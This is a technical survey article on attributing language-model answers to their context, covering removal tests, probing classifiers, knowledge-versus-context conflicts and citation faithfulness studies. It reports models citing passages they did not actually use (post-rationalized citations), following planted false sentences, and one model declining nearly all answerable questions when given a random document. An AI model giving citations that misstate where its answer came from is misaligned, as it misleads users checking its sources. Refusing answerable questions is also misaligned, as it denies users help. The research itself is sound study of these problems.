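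Xiao and colleagues' TokenShapley calculates exact Shapley values for individual tokens, but for a simpler stand-in rather than the language model itself. The stand-in stores every token in the context together with a numerical summary of the text before it. For each token in the answer, it looks up the places in the context where the preceding text was most similar and checks whether the same token came next. Exact Shapley values are quick to calculate for this kind of lookup. Its accuracy at finding the passage that human annotators had matched to a name or number was 82% to 85% on one collection. But it depends on exact matches between tokens, so it may miss a passage that the model has paraphrased. In the removal test on news summaries, TokenShapley scored 1.01, below ContextCite's 1.38 with 64 runs.

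### Sketching

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for estimating all the leave-one-out values with a number of model evaluations that does not grow with the length of the context. The method provably works if the model is "stable" in a particular mathematical sense.

To see what that means, imagine that every token has a dimmer switch, set to 0 when the token is fully present and 1 when it is gone. The log-probability of the answer then depends on the positions of all the switches. Mathematicians can write such a function as a Taylor series, a sum of terms of increasing degree. The first-degree terms describe what happens when each switch moves slightly, and the higher-degree terms describe how those effects bend and how tokens interact. Stability means that the coefficients of these terms shrink fast enough:

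combined size of the degree-r coefficients ≤ α(B) / Bʳ, for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1

The combined size is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. The guarantee uses B = 4, so the limit falls by a factor of four with each degree. The number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy stays the same as the context gets longer only if α(4) does not grow. This rules out contexts where the number of tokens with a large effect grows with length, and contexts where complicated interactions dominate.

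The algorithm moves all the switches at once by random amounts and uses calculus to estimate each token's effect. Averaging over many random settings cancels most of the interference from other tokens. The algorithm then measures the exact effects of the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable. To keep the error in proportion to a chosen number ε, it needs on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε evaluations, so halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many. The number of evaluations doesn't depend on the length of the context, but each one takes longer in a longer context. The algorithm also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which outside users of a commercial model don't usually have.

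Liaw and colleagues also prove that any method that learns about the model only through evaluations of this kind needs at least as many of them, up to a constant factor. A method that examined the model's internal workings in some other way might need fewer.

There is still little evidence that real language models are stable. The researchers tested Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, by asking it what colour a coating turns when heated. The context contained twelve short passages, one of which gave the answer, blue. They measured that passage's influence directly and kept it in place while they tried the method on the other eleven, which were irrelevant. The coefficients shrank over the four degrees they checked, as stability would require, but the check left out the passage with the largest effect. The researchers call their experiments "extremely minimal" and note that with only twelve passages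 it may be quicker to remove them one at a time.

### Influence that passes through the model's own reasoning

Suppose the leave assistant finds the employee's start date on the web page, writes in its working that she has completed a year, and then replies that she gets 16 weeks. If a researcher removes the start date but leaves the working in place, the reply may be just as probable as before, because the working still includes the fact that she has completed a year. The start date would then get a score near zero even though the reply depends on it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of ContextCite. Their example is an answer that states a man's year of birth and then his age, which follows from the year of birth.

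Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the text the model has written. Their method, CAGE, can use any existing way of scoring influence. For each sentence the model writes, CAGE scores the influence of every earlier sentence, including the model's own. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest into shares that add to 1. To find how much a sentence in the original context influenced the final answer, it multiplies the shares along each route between them and adds the results.

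In the leave example, the leave policy might account for half of the influence on the reply, and the written working for the other half. The start date might account for 0.8 of the influence on the working, and the policy for 0.2. The start date's total influence on the reply is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the policy's is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A method that ignored the working would assign the start date no influence.

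Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems into which they had inserted irrelevant sentences. They measured the fraction of relevant sentences whose influence was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE did better than the ordinary version of the same scoring method in 17 of 20 comparisons. With one method, which replaces sentences, the fraction for the 3-billion-weight Llama model rose from 0.24 to 0.42, but more than half of the relevant sentences still received too much or too little influence.

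CAGE's shares always add up to 1, so it attributes the whole answer to the visible text, even when part of the answer came from the model's weights. It also ignores any sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative scores made the results substantially worse.

### Words that make an answer less likely

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a method that keeps the negative scores. The method runs the model twice on the same fixed answer, once with the original context and once with the tokens under study replaced by end-of-text markers. It then divides the difference in the answer's log-probability among those tokens. A token with a positive score made the answer more likely, and one with a negative score made it less likely. The paper calls these effects support and opposition, but both are kinds of influence.

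Many older methods use gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in the input. Replacing a token is a large change, so an estimate based on the gradient can be far off. For example, when x goes from 0 to 3, x² changes by 9, but the gradient at 3 is 6, which would suggest a change of 6 × 3 = 18. DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two points, which is 3 and gives the correct change of 3 × 3 = 9. It applies rules like this to every operation in the model, working backwards from the answer, so that the tokens' scores add up to the measured difference in log-probability. If one passage's scores total +3 and another's total −1, masking both lowers the log-probability by 2.

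Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 13 sets of tasks, using the model Qwen3-8B and tracing the whole answer, including any written reasoning. They deleted each method's highest-scoring words first and measured how quickly the answer's probability fell. DeltaTrace did best on ten of the sets. An earlier method, FlashTrace, did best on the other three, which all required the model to look up several different items at once.

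When two parts of a calculation change together, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally, much as the Shapley value does for two passages. A word's score is therefore its share of the effect of removing all the chosen words, not a prediction of the effect of removing that word alone.

### The objection that removing text creates unnatural inputs

The tests that remove or mask text all compare the real context with a damaged one. ContextCite's shortened contexts are missing about half of the original sentences, and a model may have seen little text like that in training. If the answer becomes less likely, the cause could be the unusual input rather than the missing information.

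Removing a sentence can also change what the next one means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John instead. The test then measures the effect of adding a false statement as well as removing a true one.

Researchers have tried other ways of removing text. DeltaTrace replaces it with end-of-text markers, which keeps the remaining words in their original positions, but a row of these markers in the middle of a document is unnatural. Liaw and colleagues stop the model from attending to the removed token, which also keeps the other positions fixed but doesn't solve the "he" problem. ReAGent has another language model fill the gap with plausible text. The result reads more naturally, but the new text can itself influence the answer.

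In Walker and Ewetz's results on the arithmetic problems, the ordinary version of ReAGent scored between 0.20 and 0.31 across four models, and a method that used end-of-text markers scored between 0.19 and 0.26. More natural replacements helped only a little there, although the two methods may differ in other ways.

The objection is weaker when the segment is a whole document, web page or saved memory. Software decides whether to include each of these, so the assistant could easily have received a context without the old leave policy, but it would be unlikely to receive a policy with one sentence missing from the middle. A company that wants to know why its assistant said "16 weeks" can therefore put more trust in a test that removes whole documents, first one at a time and then in pairs.

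## Telling what came from the context from what the model already knew

Even a test that removes a whole document can mislead when the model has already learned what the document says. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives an example from software documentation. A programmer asks about df.append(), a command in pandas, a tool for handling tables of data. The context includes a passage that correctly says the command works in version 1.x. But the model may have learned this in training, and if so, it would give the same answer without the passage.

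Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.88 unaided and 0.90 with a passage that supports it. The passage's influence is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, and the difference in log-probability is also about 0.02. If the model hadn't known the fact and the passage had raised the probability from 0.05 to 0.90, its influence would have been 0.85, though it supports the answer equally well in both cases. An unrelated passage could also score 0.02, so a low score doesn't show whether the passage is irrelevant or the model didn't need it.

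Trinh and colleagues distinguish whether a segment's text contributes to the answer from whether the knowledge in it does. In the pandas example, the text contributes almost nothing, because deleting it changes little. Deletion leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, and that knowledge may contribute a great deal, because a model that had it in neither the context nor the weights would be guessing.

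This resembles the case of two passages that repeat each other, with the model's weights in place of the second passage. A researcher can test one of two repeated passages alone by putting it into an empty context. But the model still has its weights when the context is empty, so adding the passage still raises the probability by only 0.02. A Shapley value has the same problem because it averages the effects of such additions.

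### Teaching a model the facts first

Companies rarely publish their models' training data, so researchers usually can't tell which facts it contains. Trinh and colleagues got round this by teaching models a known set of facts. They fine-tuned three open models, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, by training them a little further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. After fine-tuning, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

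The researchers then built WMDP-Cyber++, a set of 1,987 questions that each come with six segments of context. Three segments come from the texts used in fine-tuning, and three come from another collection that the models did not see during fine-tuning. For each question, software found ten candidates in each collection, and GPT-4o picked the most relevant. It then joined the six segments into one readable document, with markers showing where each part came from.

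The first test, on the original models, checked whether high-scoring segments helped the model answer correctly. TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons. On Qwen3-32B, its top three segments alone restored all the accuracy that the full context had added. Removing those three from the context lost only 44% of that gain, since the remaining segments could supply much of the same information.

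Next they ran ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on each model before and after fine-tuning, and compared the two rankings of the segments. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a measure that goes up to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the ranking. Two random rankings of six segments would average about 0.33, so the lowest results are close to chance.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the scores are for. Trinh and colleagues hold that a faithful method should rank a segment the same way whether or not the model also knows its content. But if fine-tuning made a passage unnecessary, its influence fell, and a method that measures influence should score it lower. The results are evidence against using the scores to measure how well a passage supports the answer. Software that discarded low-scoring passages could remove the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

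The researchers also used the scores to label each segment "context" or "weights". The rules vary by method, but all are based on the assumption that if removing a relevant segment has little effect, the model's weights must already contain that information. With AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, a segment counts as "context" if it has at least an equal share of the total positive score. The labels were right about half the time, about as often as guessing would be. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B.

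A result near 0.50 on this test is hard to interpret. The test uses only questions that the model answered correctly without context after fine-tuning and incorrectly before it, so the model may not have needed any of the six segments. A method that correctly found that no segment influenced the answer would label all six "weights" and score exactly 0.50, because the answer key labels segments by the collection they came from and marks the three unseen ones "context".

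Fine-tuning is also only a stand-in for ordinary training. It was brief, covered one subject and used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. A model may store a fact differently if that fact appeared thousands of times in its original training. Fine-tuning can also change how a model processes any context, so overlap may not explain all of the change in the rankings. Repeating the comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated text would help separate the two effects.

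### Attention weights

Since removing text can't settle the question, researchers have looked at what happens inside the model. A model processes text through a stack of layers, often 28 or 32 in small models. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and the model turns the final version into probabilities for the next token. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's hidden state separately. The feed-forward blocks seem to hold many of the facts the model has stored.

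Each head gives every earlier token an attention weight. (These are not the model's weights, which stay fixed. The model computes attention weights afresh for each text.) The attention weights add up to 1, and the head combines information from the tokens in proportion to them:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here a₁ is the attention weight on the first token, and v₁ is a list of numbers representing the information the head takes from that token.

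A token with a high attention weight may still have little influence on the output, because the weight is multiplied by the vector v. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a token in the passage and 0.2 on one in the question, and the vectors v for those tokens have sizes 0.1 and 2. The passage token then contributes 0.08 and the question token 0.4. Attention weights also have to add up to 1, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no token is useful.

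Later layers can also remove information that an attention head takes from the context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites earlier work that found two ways a model can lose this information: heads attend to the context but fail to retain it while the model writes, or feed-forward blocks overwrite it with stored knowledge. These failures may help explain why summing attention weights worked nearly as well as ContextCite on one small model but poorly on another.

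### The Jensen–Shannon method

Another approach is to examine what the heads and feed-forward blocks produce, instead of where the heads attend. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, do this in four steps:

1. The model writes an answer with the full context.
2. Software removes one sentence at a time and has the model process the same answer again.
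3. At each token of the answer, it measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens have changed. The sentence with the largest total ranks first.
4. It removes that sentence and makes the same comparison for each head and feed-forward block, using the model's final step to translate the component's output into next-token probabilities.

The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, with M as their average:

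JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / M(x))

The sum runs over every possible token x. The result is 0 bits if P and Q are identical and 1 bit if they have no tokens in common.

If the pandas answer is a single token, either "yes" or "no", a change in its probability from 0.88 to 0.90 gives a divergence of about 0.0007 bits, while a change from 0.05 to 0.90 gives about 0.62 bits. Li and colleagues suggest flagging an answer as "low-evidence" when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, since the model either answered from its weights or received irrelevant passages. This does not resolve the ambiguity, because the method still starts by removing a sentence, and the pandas passage would score far below the threshold.

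The method finds useful sentences. On three sets of questions, the accuracy of its top choice was about 10.7% higher on average than that of competing methods, including ContextCite. The test counted a choice as correct if it matched the sentence marked in the dataset as supporting the answer, so it measured support more directly than influence.

The heads that responded most were mainly in the higher layers. To check the ranking, the researchers switched off the top ten heads. This changed the output by 2.23 on average, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The result for random heads varied widely (a spread of 0.76), so the difference between the averages is less clear than it looks. The researchers also turned down five highly ranked components by up to 30% when these seemed to push the model away from its answer. Qwen2-7B then contradicted facts in its context 8.2% of the time, down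 from 13.4%, and its score for factual accuracy hardly changed. Turning down random components reduced the rate only to 12.7% and lowered accuracy. This experiment used one model and 200 questions.

A list of important attention heads may not apply to other prompts. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) describes earlier work in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured stored knowledge could switch roles when the strength of the conflict between these two sources changed slightly.

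### How far a passage moves the hidden state

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer in three open models. Relevant documents left it close to where it was with no document, while random ones moved it far away, which is the reverse of what one might expect.

Yeh and Li conclude that relevant documents mostly confirm what a model already knows. They also conclude that these documents have limited effect on questions the model can't answer unaided, but their figures make this doubtful. With a relevant document, Gemma3-27B correctly answered 65.2% of the trivia questions it had failed to answer alone. So a small shift in the model's hidden state can come with a large change in its answers.

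The large shifts in the hidden state seem to have more to do with refusals. Given a random document, Gemma3-27B declined to answer 97.6% of the trivia questions it could answer without one. The base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, declined only 3.8%, and its hidden state barely moved. The distance the hidden state moves may mostly reflect whether the model is about to answer or decline, in which case it would be of little use for telling where an answer came from.

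### Classifiers that read the source

A more direct approach is to train a classifier, a small program that takes the hidden state as input and labels each answer as coming from the context or the weights. Training requires examples where the source is already clear. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, made them from Wikipedia passages. They picked names from each passage and asked the model, in three different ways, to recall each name without the passage. If the model succeeded at least once, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to supply it from its weights. Otherwise, they left the name in. They then added an unfinished sentence that the name would complete and recorded the hidden state as the model completed it.

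Their main classifier is linear, so it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, using learned weights. They trained one for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The F1 scores below account for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New Wikipedia examples, at the first token of the answer | F1 0.91–0.92 |
| New Wikipedia examples, at the last token of the name | F1 0.94–0.96 |
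| Control: classifiers that see only the passage text | F1 0.65–0.68 |
| Two other sets of questions | 92–99.6% correct |
| Passages that contradict the model's knowledge | F1 0.77–0.81 |
| The same, facts about companies only | F1 0.37–0.63 |
| Known answer, also present in an unrelated passage | 72% correct |

The control shows that the wording of the passages reveals part of the answer, but the hidden state adds a lot. The high scores on the two other sets are weaker evidence, because every question in one set came with a passage and none in the other did, so a classifier could do well by detecting whether there was a passage. Brink and colleagues checked for this by pairing questions the model could already answer with random passages, and the classifier still assigned 92% of those answers to the weights.

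Performance fell most on subjects that were missing from the training examples, such as which company owns a product. The classifier also did worse when the right answer appeared by chance in an unrelated passage. A more complex, non-linear classifier scored only 54% in those cases, close to guessing. Even the 72% figure is uncertain, because the model may sometimes have copied the answer from the unrelated passage, which would make "context" the correct label.

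For the pandas question, the most relevant result is that the classifier labeled 87.1% of cases "context" when the model knew the answer and the passage also gave it. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that models use the context over their own knowledge when both are available. That may be right, but the classifier was trained only on examples with a single source, and nobody knows the correct labels for examples with two. It could be detecting that a fitting passage contains the answer. The same passage could score near zero under removal without contradicting the classifier, because the model can read an answer from a passage it doesn't need.

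A readable signal also doesn't have to play any part in producing the answer. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested this by editing the hidden state. They gave small open models false claims, worded either confidently ("The grass is definitely purple") or as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the confident claims about 90% of the time and the rumours 14%. To find the part of the hidden state that tracked the wording, the researchers used prompts whose claims were true and subtracted the average hidden state for rumours from the average for confident claims.

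They then swapped that part between matching pairs of prompts at eight layers. The swaps shrank the gap between confident claims and rumours by 68% in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in OLMo, while random swaps barely changed it. So this part of the hidden state affects which source the model follows, although a complete exchange would have reversed the gap, not just shrunk it.

On questions about countries and states, however, swapping Shih and colleagues' signal at any single layer had an effect of 0.038 at most, even though the signal found with one set of questions distinguished confident claims from rumours in the other set almost perfectly. Editing several layers together might have had a larger effect, as it did with colours. Still, the result suggests that classifiers like the one Brink and colleagues trained might be detecting a by-product of the process that chooses the answer.

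### When the two sources disagree

A simpler way to test whether a model uses a passage is to change the fact in it. If the pandas passage said that df.append() did not work in version 1.x, and the model's answer changed to match, the model must have used the passage. The test's weakness is that a model may treat a passage differently when it contradicts what the model already knows.

Jeripity Venkata used false sentences to test five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In one test, the false sentence came just before the question. In another, the model first answered on its own, then received the false sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. A third test, on 100 of the questions, included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed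 the false sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

Many of the questions were obscure, and the models answered only 40% to 62% of them correctly without help, so they often had no correct knowledge to rely on. But Claude still followed the lone false sentence 98.7% of the time on the third of the questions about the best-known subjects, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the whole result. The subject's fame mattered more when a model had already given its own answer. In that case, Claude switched to the false answer on 95.3% of the most obscure questions and 71.7% of the best-known ones.

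The instruction had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question such as what Poland's capital is. Larger models tended to rely more on stored knowledge, but this varied between model families. Some small models followed the context only because they had no stored answer. When the prompt contained no false statement, several of them could not name the author of any book in the test.

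Irrelevant text could also change whether a model answered from the context or from its training. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In other models, the same paragraph lowered that share by up to 38.8 percentage points. The wording of the question mattered even more. Qwen3-14B never gave the capital it had learned in training when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. A company that tests its assistant by planting a wrong figure in the leave policy therefore needs to keep the employee's question word for word.

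## Sources that support an answer and sources that produced it

Removing or altering a document can show whether it changed an answer, but someone who opens a citation usually wants to know whether the document supports what the model wrote. Researchers have used "attribution" for both, so Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave them separate names in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution identifies sources that helped cause it.

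A source corroborates a statement if it contains the statement word for word, paraphrases it, or contains information that implies it. This doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same statement if a different model had written it.

The formal definition of contributive attribution compares a model with one trained without a particular document. In an appendix, Worledge and colleagues extend this to the context by comparing the model's answer with what the same model would write if a source were missing. This comparison measures influence, but they also distinguish a change in probability from a change in meaning. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If it would have written "3,475,000 meters" without a certain source, the source affected only the wording, but if it would have written "at least 3,000 kilometers", the source affected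 the content. Either effect could lower the log-probability of the original answer when the source is removed.

### Four kinds of citation

A cited passage can support the answer, influence it, do both or do neither. The examples below build on one in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a passage.

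| | The passage influenced the answer | The passage did not influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the answer | The model takes the answer from a passage that names Berlin as the capital | The model knows the answer from training and cites the same passage because it agrees |
| It does not support the answer | The model reads that Germany's parliament sits in Berlin and guesses that Berlin is the capital | The model knows the answer from training and cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife |

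The passage about parliament is weak evidence because a country's parliament can sit outside its capital, as the Dutch one does. The two cases on the right are post-rationalization, in which a model produces a statement without using a passage and then cites that passage for it. In both cases in the top row, the user sees the same answer and citation, so they can't tell which case occurred by reading the passage.

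Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the passage both supports the statement and helped cause it. Other researchers use "faithfulness" to mean support alone, so a high faithfulness score may not measure whether the passage influenced the statement.

A passage can also influence an answer without being cited. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) notes that AI search tools visit pages they don't cite. Some of those pages may have affected the answer.

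### Citation precision and recall

Two common measures of citation quality are:

- citation recall, the share of an answer's statements that have support from their citations;
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement beside them.

Suppose an answer about parental leave makes four statements and gives five citations. If three of the statements have full support, recall is 3/4, or 75%. If four of the citations support their statements, precision is 4/5, or 80%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score:

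F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 for this answer is about 0.77. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) traces the two measures to 2023 work on AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang.

The judge, who may be a person or another language model, checks whether the cited text supports the statement and doesn't examine the model that wrote the answer. Someone could take a finished answer, search for passages that agree with it, attach them as citations and get a perfect score. The measures therefore don't show whether the cited sources influenced the answer.

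Even as measures of support, citation precision and recall can miss what matters to the user. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The model's answer has five citations for the fact that *The Choice* is a novel and none for "three months", the part the user asked about. Precision could still be perfect, and the missing citation would lower recall no more than a missing citation for a trivial detail would.

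### How often citations hold up in AI products

In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google and examined the AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear with the search results. Software compared 12,175 statements with the pages they cited and found support for 47.1%. In a sample of 100 statements, the software found support for 54% and human checkers for 67%. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements had support, with a range of 45% to 69%. A fifth of all the statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. One overview, answering a parent whose child had bumped their head, advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited contained that advice.

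Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete when another model graded them against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest. Google's model may be answering mostly from its weights, with the citations added afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues point out that the cited pages may also be out of date or differ from medical consensus. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

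*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, all with web search. Of the 761,495 citations the researchers could check, 30.6% distorted the source or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9%, and GPT-5's was 42.3%. Some of these companies have since released newer models. The study used questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and a different automated judge, so its results don't show that Google's overviews are worse than other products.

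Even when the error rate is low, an answer with more citations is more likely to contain a bad one. A Claude Sonnet model got 13.1% of its citations wrong, but it gave nearly 13 per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one bad citation.

Many citations support only part of a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers and other records that three Chinese models gave in answers to biomedical research questions. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A yes-or-no measure can make a model's citations look good or bad depending on how the judge counts partial support.

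### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised a test for post-rationalization and ran it on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights from the company Cohere:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and adds citations.
2. The researchers copy a phrase that has a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

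The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was a random document. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The researchers concluded that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted phrase.

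Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added that control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and about 500 questions from each of four collections. Three of these (Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID) draw on Wikipedia, and the fourth, RAGTruth, on other web pages. The model received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. For each sentence, software picked the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to the end of a passage the answer had not cited. The passage the model had originally cited stayed in the context.

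In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

The control shows how much of this the planted words cause:

effect of planting = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

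In this version of the test, the second rate must be zero because removing the four words restores the original context. The software always chooses the most probable token, so the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage. The planting therefore accounts for the whole measured rate, which for the Qwen model was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth.

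In another version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. They first counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer. Without the planted words, this rate was 100%, because they had chosen only passages that the model already cited. Planting lowered it by 10 to 21 percentage points, to between 79% and 90%, which without the baseline would look like post-rationalization on a huge scale. When they counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

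This doesn't necessarily undermine Wallat and colleagues' 55%, since they meant to count only citations for the planted phrase. Their 57% is still about four times the highest rate Khan and Bhuyan found for the Qwen model in the matching version. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the phrase reappeared, which raises their rate but probably explains less than half of the gap, because the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of Khan and Bhuyan's answers even with nothing planted. The models and prompts also differed.

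### Why rewarding correct answers didn't help

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its final answer matched a reference answer. The table gives the percentage of citations that moved to the altered passage.

| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
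|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Search-R1 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| ReSearch | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Search | 14.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

Only one of the twelve differences from the original model was statistically significant. R-Search's rate on RAGTruth was three points higher, which is worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven points, so a smaller improvement is still possible.

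The likely reason is that the reward doesn't depend on citations. An agent that gives the right answer but cites the wrong passage gets the same reward as one that cites the right passage. But the test may understate the agents' abilities, because their developers had trained them to run their own searches over several turns, while Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions set, while the original model declined 30%.

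### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful, but they measured only how often a citation moves when its words appear somewhere else.

In the Heath Ledger example, the model may have taken its first answer from the Ledger article, in which case the first citation was faithful. It may have used the article again the second time but cited the wrong passage. Or it may have known the cast from training and used neither passage. The citation could have changed in any of these cases, so the change doesn't show where the original answer came from.

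Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model could also have moved to citing the altered passage because it was following the prompt, which told it to answer only from the passages. The altered passage does contain some of the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan did not check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

An unchanged citation is also inconclusive, because a model could answer from its weights, then look for the best-matching passage and choose the Ledger article both times. The true rate of post-rationalization could therefore be higher or lower than 14%. The test does show that a few copied words can change which source a model cites, which is a good reason not to treat citations as a record of where an answer came from.

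Wallat and colleagues suggest a more direct check, changing the relevant fact in the cited passage. If the model relied on that passage, it should change its answer or use other evidence. Removing the passage before planting anything would also help, although neither test fully solves the problem that the model may have learned the fact in training.

### How a model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the point where its next token can be either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop, which ends the sentence. In their example, the context contains "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the model has just named Kampala in reply to a question about Uganda's capital.

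The researchers ran each question once with a helpful document and once with an unrelated one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how this changed the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop:

score = (preference after copying − preference with the unrelated document) / (preference with the helpful document − preference with the unrelated document)

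When the researchers copied values from the helpful run into the unrelated one, a score of 0 meant the copied values made no difference, and 1 meant they fully restored the preference for a citation.

The model's decision to cite seemed to depend heavily on a name that appeared in both the document and the question. The first layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and information about the match then appears at "Uganda" in the question. Copying the values at that second "Uganda" from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then add to the decision. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the effect, while restoring a single head usually recovered only 10% to 30%, so several conditions apparently have to hold before the model cites.

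Van Dort and Heuss expected that if the model was citing the document because it had taken the answer from there, the values at the answer itself, "Kampala", would be decisive. Those values were not among the most important. The researchers could also change the citations while barely affecting the answers. When they made the components that favour citing 20% stronger, over 90% of the missing citations appeared.

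*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) takes this to show that the decision to cite a passage is separable from whether the passage was the source of the answer. That goes too far, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they don't know how much citing and answering overlap. They also studied one small model, mostly with one document at a time. The unrelated documents were random facts, so the model could usually have told them from helpful ones by checking for a matching name. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would have been a harder test. If other models also rely on matching names, that would help explain why adding Heath Ledger's name to a plot summary can get the summary cited.

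### Training citations with removal tests

A developer who wants citations to reflect influence can reward a model for them directly. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, did this by testing what happens to the probability of a statement when the cited sentences are missing from the context, and when they are the only ones left:

drop = log p(statement | whole context) − log p(statement | context without the cited sentences)

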